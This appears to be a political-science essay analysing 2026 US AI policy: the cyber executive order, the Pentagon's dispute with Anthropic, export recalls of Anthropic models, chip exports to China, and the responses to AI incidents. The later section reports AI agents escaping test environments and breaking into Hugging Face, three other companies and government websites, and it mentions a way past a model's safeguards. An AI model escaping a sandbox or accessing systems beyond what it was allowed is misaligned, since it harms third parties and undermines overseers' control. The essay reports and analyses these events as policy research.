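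Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credits Sacks and Baasch with pushing for the licensing clause, and Sacks with securing the shorter review and a voluntary framework. But the framework was already voluntary in May, and the draft already contained the licensing clause word for word. Sacks may have won those two points during the earlier drafting, but the cancellation did not produce them.

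Industry officials had asked for 14 days, so the cut from 90 days in the draft to 30 gave them about four-fifths of the reduction they wanted. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying releases. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the case for the order outweighed its drawbacks, but agreed that 90 days was a real burden in a fast-moving race. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months, and they doubted that CAISI had the staff to review so many.

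The public may still have to wait more than 30 days after the government gets a model. The text counts the 30 days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, although several reports describe the period as running up to public release. If a developer gave the government 30 days and those partners another 30, the public would get the model about two months after the government did.

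In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks also said that participants in the discussions had agreed to cover only models that were a large step up in cyber capability, such as Mythos, and not each new version of an existing model. The order doesn't contain that limit. It lets the NSA set the threshold, and a minor update could cross it.

Biden's order set a public numerical threshold, so a company could calculate for itself whether its model was covered. Under Trump's order, a developer may have to ask the government, because the benchmark is secret. Ball called the secrecy a mistake because even most researchers would not know when they were crossing the threshold. Secrecy may make it harder for attackers to learn what the government can detect, but it also gives officials more discretion. That fits the prediction that officials expand their own powers,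 although companies can still choose not to take part.

Some companies wanted something like the NSA's role, even though it looks like a victory for the security agencies. One person told Cai and colleagues that industry officials had pushed for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The NSA already had the final say in the version that officials described to companies two days before the planned signing. Treasury's role is harder to attribute to the developers, since an industry source complained to Axios that it was unclear what expertise the department had.

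CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* suggests that Treasury got the clearinghouse because officials wanted to protect the financial sector and because Bessent had been dealing with developers himself. Banks would gain from early warning of software flaws, so a Marxist could say that officials were protecting one part of business from another. But none of the reports shows banks asking for the order. Letters from banks to the Treasury in April or May would be useful evidence.

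### What changed in twelve days

The pressure to revive the order came from officials who still wanted it and from companies that expected one eventually, not from a new disaster. Officials had known about Mythos since April, and press accounts of the revival do not mention any attack or discovery in late May.

Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, worked to revive the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it could not put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend, and Trump made the decision on Monday 1 June at a meeting with Bessent, Cairncross and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which Sacks joined by phone. WIRED's sources say Trump approved the order that night because he felt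 enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

Bessent also wanted to hurry because he hoped to explore a similar arrangement with China, according to a single anonymous source, and those talks had been on hold while the administration settled its own policy. This fits Skocpol's view that officials' dealings with other states give them aims of their own. There is no report that it persuaded Trump.

Sacks's change of position suggests that the review's length mattered more to him than his other objections. He had warned that a voluntary system could become mandatory, and the shorter review did almost nothing to prevent that. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works for a lobbying firm, makes this point in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), arguing that Sacks won the battle over delay but "lost the war" when Trump signed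 nearly the same document.

Cooksey is right about the institutions but too dismissive of the 60 days. If Sacks is correct that companies can comply without delaying their releases, the order burdens them very little. Both sides could reasonably think they had done well, since officials got a formal system that includes the NSA and Treasury, and companies got most of the time they had requested.

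Public opinion was moving in favour of oversight, but it is hard to tell whether this influenced the decision. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president to require testing and approval of powerful models. The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters supported government testing before release. The group has a stake in that result, though other polls also found that most Republicans were worried about AI.

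Trump signed the order privately, although Duncan and Zakrzewski note that he often uses signings to control the news. If he had been responding mainly to these voters, he would have had reason to sign in public and take credit. The order was also much weaker than Bannon's group wanted. Voters' concern may have made Wiles more determined to revive it, but confirming that would require evidence from inside the White House, such as polling memos from late May.

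### Which explanations fit

Kingdon's account fits the drafting best. Mythos created an opportunity, and officials used it to advance an older proposal for early access. State autonomy also fits, because Bessent and other officials treated the risk as a security problem and spent weeks working on a response. The first drafts from April could distinguish between the two accounts. They would favour state autonomy if they showed that Treasury or the NSA had written down a review system before OpenAI or Anthropic suggested one.

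The cancellation fits a narrower form of business power than Stigler described. The largest developers disagreed, and one well-connected investor reached the president at the right moment. Lindblom's theory of structural power fits Trump's stated reason. He said the order could have been a "blocker" and stressed AI's benefits to the economy. But the economy depended on AI just as much twelve days later, so structural power can't explain why he then signed. It may explain why every version stayed voluntary.

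The split among the companies gives some support to the bootleggers and Baptists account. Anthropic and OpenAI were already limiting access to their strongest cyber models, so an early-access system would have changed their plans less than those of a rival that released models widely at once. That may be partly why they supported the order. But no published report shows either company seeking a longer review to slow down competitors, and a voluntary system would do little to hinder a rival that can decline to join.

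Skocpol's theory best explains the revival. Officials who wanted the order kept working on it after the president had publicly rejected it, and they succeeded without a new crisis or an election. But this is weak evidence that the state can override AI companies, because the officials won by shortening the review until enough of the industry accepted it. That is closest to what Nordlinger called persuasion, except that both sides changed their positions. A company that disliked the result could refuse to take part, although the export directive of 12 June soon showed that officials had other powers they could use.

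## Do national security agencies overrule AI and chip companies?

Ten days after Trump signed the order of 2 June, the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's two most capable models off the market. If Krasner was right that American officials defy corporations most readily over war and foreign policy, AI and chip companies should lose disputes over national security. The Commerce Department's directive is one test of that prediction, and the Pentagon's attempt to punish Anthropic for limiting military use of its model is another. The longest-running test is the dispute over selling advanced chips to China, in which Nvidia lost repeatedly and then won a large concession.

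Governments competing for technological dominance may also give their AI firms subsidies, regulatory loopholes and protection from antitrust law, as Singh and Reuel (2025) point out in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, try to explain when officials choose control instead. Governments depend on private experts for military AI, and tight control makes those experts less useful. But military AI is also too dangerous and important for officials to leave alone. Johansen and Kruck argue that fast technological change favours light rules and that geopolitical competition favours control. When change is fast and competition is intense, they expect strict rules backed by monitoring and penalties. They don't expect any arrangement to last, because officials become dissatisfied with each one.

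Overruling a company by coercion is different from regulating it for safety. A safety rule requires companies of a certain kind to prevent some harm, and those that comply can carry on with their business. Officials coerce a company when they threaten it with a loss to get something they want, whether or not that makes anyone safer. One measure can do both, but asking what the company would have to do to end the penalty helps to tell them apart.

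### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use

Until late 2025 Anthropic was a trusted military supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, which is mostly undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

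In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law without foreseeing what AI could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

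Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designations on 3 March.

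Much of the technology industry sided with Anthropic, at least in court. Trade associations including TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council filed a brief supporting the company (Industry Trade Associations, 2026), according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in a personal capacity. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes the institute's brief as the only one supporting the government. Judging by these briefs, officials overrode a large part of the industry.

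The trade associations defended Anthropic in principle, but OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and took over some of the business. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised its concerns. The structural power Lindblom described depends on officials needing what a company can withhold, and they need that company less when a competitor will supply the same thing.

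The government still needed Anthropic to some extent. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designations, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Michael had just written the memo calling the company an unacceptable threat. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, several agencies sought access to it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, use the model in cyber operations.

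Anthropic could have avoided the penalty by removing two limits on its own product, so the Pentagon was coercing the company, not regulating it for safety. In the government's defense, the America First Policy Institute contends that officials accountable to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war, and that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without meaning harm. That is a good reason to buy from another vendor, but it doesn't justify stopping a military contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

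### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth used two statutes, which different courts reviewed. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that foreign suppliers might compromise military computer systems. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system or maliciously add an unwanted function to it. The judge in California temporarily blocked the designation under this statute on 26 March, and the government appealed, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026).

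On 27 August the same judge ruled that the administration had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company due process and misused the statute. The government's whole justification was Michael's four-page memo, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company presented undisputed evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. He also counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The government was expected to appeal this ruling as well (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

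The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, upholding Hegseth's designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute the California judge's view that the older statute requires a bad motive. The majority held that the 2018 act doesn't, so Hegseth only had to show that his concern was reasonable. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 act required malicious intent too.

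The courts also drew different conclusions from similar evidence. The majority in Washington gave weight to Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California judge found that in a similar incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had quickly helped to fix the problem. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and might add others. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges' view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

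Judicial deference may help explain why security officials can act against a company when other officials can't. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation after weighing one company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing military procurement "during an active military conflict". A health or consumer agency would struggle to get that deference. Such deference would produce the pattern Krasner found even if the Pentagon were no more insulated from business than any other department.

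On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, so officials have so far won a much narrower ban than the boycott Hegseth announced.

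### Memorandum 11

On 5 June, while both cases were pending, Trump extended the Pentagon's demand to the other agencies that do national security work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can stop the government from using an AI system its personnel depend on. A company also may not disable, degrade or materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

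Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, as far as the law permits. They can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it, but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum binds companies only through their government contracts, so a company that doesn't want government work can ignore it.

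It's unclear whether the provision covers terms of use like Anthropic's. Chatham House describes the memorandum as an instruction to drop companies that limit how the government uses their technology. But the text refers to the "capability" to prevent use, and the California judge found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its military terms. The wording better fits a model trained to refuse certain tasks. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because Amodei objected that the law permits too much.

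The provision turns a dispute with one company into general policy and expands officials' powers, as Skocpol would expect. The exceptions suggest that its drafters expected to keep needing companies that broke the rules. Other parts of the memorandum try to reduce that dependence by telling agencies to buy models from several vendors, hire more technical staff and set up a reserve of outside AI experts. In Johansen and Kruck's terms, the government was imposing hard contractual rules while trying to build some of the expertise it lacked.

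### Switching off Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Under export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country can count as an export. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users in its huge public audience, so it switched both models off for everyone within about a day.

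The two sides agree that the immediate reason for the recall was a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious it was. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic said the problem was narrow and posed no greater risk than other models already on sale. It disputed that this justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

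In *AIPolitics 21*, a newsletter essay written that week, Saunders relays the government's account as David Sacks described it. In that account, a trusted partner found the weakness, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Officials then "reluctantly" used export controls and promised to lift them once Anthropic fixed the problem. Saunders adds that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method, although Anthropic says the White House never mentioned China to the company.

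The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the warning to the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. But because the government learned of the dangerous flaw from a chief executive, it wasn't insulated from industry, even though it acted against another company. The government also depended on private experts for the information, as Johansen and Kruck would expect.

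If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic could have ended the restriction by repairing its safeguards, so the directive was a kind of safety regulation. The government improvised it, without a published standard or a hearing, and applied it to only one company. Two days earlier, Amodei had called for mandatory third-party testing and a power to block unsafe models under clear legal procedures. The government used a similar power without those procedures. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson suggested that Anthropic might still benefit, because officials had set a precedent for the advance approval it wanted. Saunders concludes that this reading is too clever, and that seems right, because it assumes foresight that nobody showed that week.

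Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of security policy. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, so this is some evidence against a vendetta, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

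The administration retreated in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos to more organisations, including some abroad.

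### Chips for China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports that could threaten national security. Since October 2022, the department has used this power to limit which of these chips can go to China.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Tighter |
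| October 2023 | Wider limits, which catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to avoid the first rules | Tighter |
| April 2025 | A licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| August 2025 | H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | An interim rule on renting restricted chips through overseas data centres | Tighter |

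The first rules are good evidence of state autonomy. The Biden administration issued them almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few voters had heard of frontier AI, so public concern about AI can't have been the reason. Three weeks before the rules were issued, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in such technologies. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales in one of its biggest markets, redesigned its chips to fall just under the limits, and officials responded by extending the limits. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later called the controls a failure.

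The controls also meet the test for regulation, because they applied to a class of chips and a company could comply by not exporting those chips without a licence. But their purpose was to preserve a military and technological lead, so they are weak evidence of whether officials would impose safety rules on models sold at home.

The H200 decision went the other way. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Trump administration allowed the sales after months of lobbying by Huang, who had built a close relationship with the president. China was as much a rival in December 2025 as in 2022, so geopolitics alone would not lead us to expect a change. Nvidia and its supporters argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If officials can defend both banning and allowing the same sale as a way to beat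 China, we can't tell from Krasner's prediction alone which they will choose.

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Huang's lobbying therefore changed the policy without bringing Nvidia many sales.

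Several events may explain the timing of the November rule. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping China get restricted chips. Huang resigned on 12 November. Four days later the Commerce Department issued the rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad.

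Democrats had also won both houses of Congress on 3 November and were promising to investigate Nvidia and the administration. The scandal and the election came too close together for us to separate their effects by date. Congress had been discussing the rental loophole since at least 2024, which fits Kingdon's view that a crisis revives an older proposal. A draft of the rule from before 29 October would show that the scandal only hastened it.

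While his officials tightened the rules, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang as chief executive, and it did so by 23 November. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal that Lau and colleagues describe would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying top-end chips or using them remotely, which would make it harder for a president to grant another exception.

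### The Megaspeed investigation

Krasner never identified what insulates an office from business, but the Megaspeed case gives some direct evidence that the Commerce Department may not have been insulated. According to the Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and Commerce passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

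This sequence doesn't prove that Nvidia stopped the investigation. The Justice Department prosecutes export crimes, so the agents may have referred the case because they had found something serious. If so, there should be records of prosecutors working on it in 2026. A referral memo written before the lawyers made contact would also clear the department of the most damaging suspicion.

The delay that followed is harder to explain. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to that company, without waiting for a prosecution. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November 2026, about a year after passing on the case and 25 days after the Times published the intelligence officials' conclusion. If nothing but the publicity had changed, the department could have acted earlier but needed public pressure to act. It may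 also have held back to protect a criminal investigation.

House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but have not established that the holdings did. Such holdings would fail Trimberger's test of insulation even if they never affected a decision, because outsiders could not be confident that the department was acting independently.

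### What the reversals show

Officials may drop a restriction that a company opposed because the company influenced them, because they couldn't make the restriction work, or because the president changed his mind or disliked it from the start. Each explanation should leave different evidence. The company's influence can explain the decision only if the company was in contact with officials beforehand and got terms close to what it asked for. If officials couldn't make the restriction work, they should have had trouble enforcing it or judging whether the danger had passed. A president's preference is easiest to see when he acts against both his agencies and the companies.

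The decision to allow H200 sales fits the business power explanation best, because it followed months of lobbying and gave Nvidia much of what it wanted. But Trump's preferences and Nvidia's influence are difficult to separate, since Huang lobbied the president personally. Trump may have wanted the sales anyway, to bring in money or as a concession in talks with China. His later effort to get Huang reinstated suggests that he also valued the relationship for its own sake. The government's capacity to regulate explains little, because the Commerce Department had been restricting similar chips for three years.

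Capacity matters more in the June reversal. Officials chose a restriction that no company could apply to foreigners alone, and it also cut off the Americans and allies who were using Mythos to repair their systems. They first changed it to let selected American organisations back in, as we would expect if they were trying to make the order workable. Saunders compares the episode to the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon under export law and eventually relaxed the controls after the software had spread abroad. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic could still switch its models off. It better explains why officials used export law at all, since they had few other legal powers over a model already on sale.

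The June reversal may not have been a defeat for officials. Sacks had said that the restriction would end when Anthropic fixed the weakness. If the company did so before 30 June, the government got what it asked for in 18 days. If nothing important changed in the model, pressure from customers and allies or the government's own doubts would better explain the reversal. The technical exchanges between Anthropic and the Commerce Department that month would be the best evidence of which happened.

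For most of June, the administration barred British users from Anthropic's models while it was willing to license powerful chips to Chinese companies. Ball called the combination "cartoonish". Treating allies more harshly than China is odd for a policy driven by rivalry with China. One reason may be that the June directive was a hurried emergency measure, while the chip sales followed months of negotiation. Another may be that Huang had access to the president and Amodei mostly did not.

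That is a problem for Krasner's view that the White House is well insulated, even where his prediction holds. In these cases, Huang won his concession at the White House, and Jassy took his warning there. The Commerce agents investigating Megaspeed were further from the president and perhaps better insulated, but they lacked the authority to finish the case themselves.

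## Why did the AI incidents of mid-2026 bring no binding federal law?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself.) Several other breaches came to light over the next ten weeks. The United States still had no comprehensive AI law on 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). If crises make governments regulate, these incidents should have given a federal law a good chance.

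### What officials knew, and when

OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated testing environment and got into several outside systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced the break-in before it knew who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test.

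Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In September OpenAI reported that its models had also interacted unexpectedly with American government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The company said the models had reached only public information (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Separately, an agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal.

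Officials can respond only to attacks they know about, so the disclosure dates matter more here than the attack dates. The attack dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Anadolu Agency and the Associated Press.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic models hack three companies during tests | Tests dating back to April | 30 July |
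| OpenAI models interact with US government websites | Summer | Late September |

The Hugging Face attack comes closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event than Mythos does, because it was sudden, had identifiable victims and became public within days.

### What the executive branch did

For the first few weeks, the White House mostly continued the voluntary reviews that Trump had ordered in June. By late July it had shared draft standards with the leading developers and was collecting their comments. On 4 August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

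The administration had also considered a stronger measure, an independent regulator to vet models. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that it might set one up based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The report came one day after Hugging Face's announcement and four days before OpenAI came forward, so the idea almost certainly predated the crisis.

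The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further than the White House. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over risks to consumers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* calls this the first official American regulatory action on rogue AI agents. The FTC planned to demand information and compel testimony from the companies and from METR, a research group that tests AI models. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violations.

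It's unclear whether the Hugging Face attack prompted the investigation. In an earlier version of the story, Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says*, a source said the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had launched the investigation before the attack. In the later version, a senior FTC official said only that Ferguson was already concerned about the companies and that the attack made the matter more urgent.

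Ferguson showed little of that urgency in public. On 19 August, four weeks after OpenAI came forward, he said the FTC's AI enforcement focused on companies whose products didn't live up to their marketing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). By late September he suggested that developers should be liable when agents they had instructed in cybersecurity tests went on to hack someone. The FTC normally has to pass a formal resolution to authorise compulsory demands, and the resolution's date and wording would help to show whether the attack started the investigation or changed its direction.

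In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. An inquiry like this can produce evidence for a bill, but it can't impose a rule.

Trump showed no interest in a new law. He has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax, though he has also said the government can use existing laws against companies whose products cause harm. Axios reported in mid-September that he had rejected guardrails on AI, saying the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president.

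On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Its four leaders include Ferguson, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. The group's job is to coordinate federal policy and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. (He signed an order the same day telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The accord fits on one page and asks each company for four things, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists:

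- controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

The influence of the July incidents is clearest in the accord's first item, where companies also promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The incidents therefore seem to have affected what the government asked for, even though the request was not binding.

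The accord is not enforceable as law, because Congress didn't pass it and it sets no penalties. It also provides no government-appointed auditor or common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could run very different audits and both claim to have complied. The companies will largely define their own obligations, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring.

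The FTC may be able to enforce part of it indirectly. The agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit might be in trouble. But that would not require any company to have an audit.

In the text of the accord reproduced by The Western Journal, the signatories accept that there might one day be good reason to make the four steps compulsory. Biden had turned part of a similar set of promises into a legal duty, but Trump's officials seemed to prefer to keep theirs voluntary. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

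### When companies asked to slow down

Some of the companies had already asked for more than the accord by the time they signed it. In the second week of September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to deliberately slow AI development so that safety work could catch up. He warned that within as little as six months, agents could be able to shut down the internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed that the industry needed to slow down, according to the news agency ANI.

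A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Developers could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Amodei therefore asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

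Ferguson was hostile to the proposal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," which means building a barrier that protects established companies from new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about the proposal, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

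Ferguson's suspicion is essentially Stigler's theory, and whether it is fair depends on the terms. If three leading developers slowed down and nobody else had to, their rivals could catch up, so the slowdown would do little to protect the leaders from competition. If the government also required every new developer to pass expensive tests, the leaders might well gain. OpenAI delayed its newest model in late September because of safety concerns, which is better evidence of sincerity than a request for an exemption because the company gave something up by delaying.

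The companies may not have needed an antitrust exemption for everything they wanted to discuss. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for one. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division also seemed to think existing law was enough, and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Under a 2014 federal policy statement, sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But the statement doesn't clearly cover an agreement about how fast to develop models, and plaintiffs have already sued the companies for allegedly coordinating their pace.

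This conflict between the state and industry was unusual because some of the largest developers asked for rules and for help in slowing down, while the official who enforces competition law publicly expressed distrust of them. Nordlinger might have counted a government refusal of these requests as autonomous action, even though it would have left the companies under fewer restraints than some of them said they wanted.

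### The FRONTIER Act

The leading safety bill in the House was mostly ready before the crisis, as Kingdon would expect. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. They then split it up, because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. The copy that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stamped the morning of 22 July, about a day or less after OpenAI came forward. The incident may have helped the bill get attention, but its drafters had little time to respond to it.

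The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's order, and counts later modifications towards the total. Its duties increase with the developer's size. Companies would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would assess the largest developers continually, according to BillTrack50.

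It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* summarises the definition of such a risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

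Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only by using this power. The bill might therefore have prevented the commerce secretary from using export law against Anthropic on those grounds in June. Skocpol would expect officials to seek new powers, but here legislators would also limit the powers officials had been improvising. A developer worried about another sudden order might reasonably prefer the bill to the status quo.

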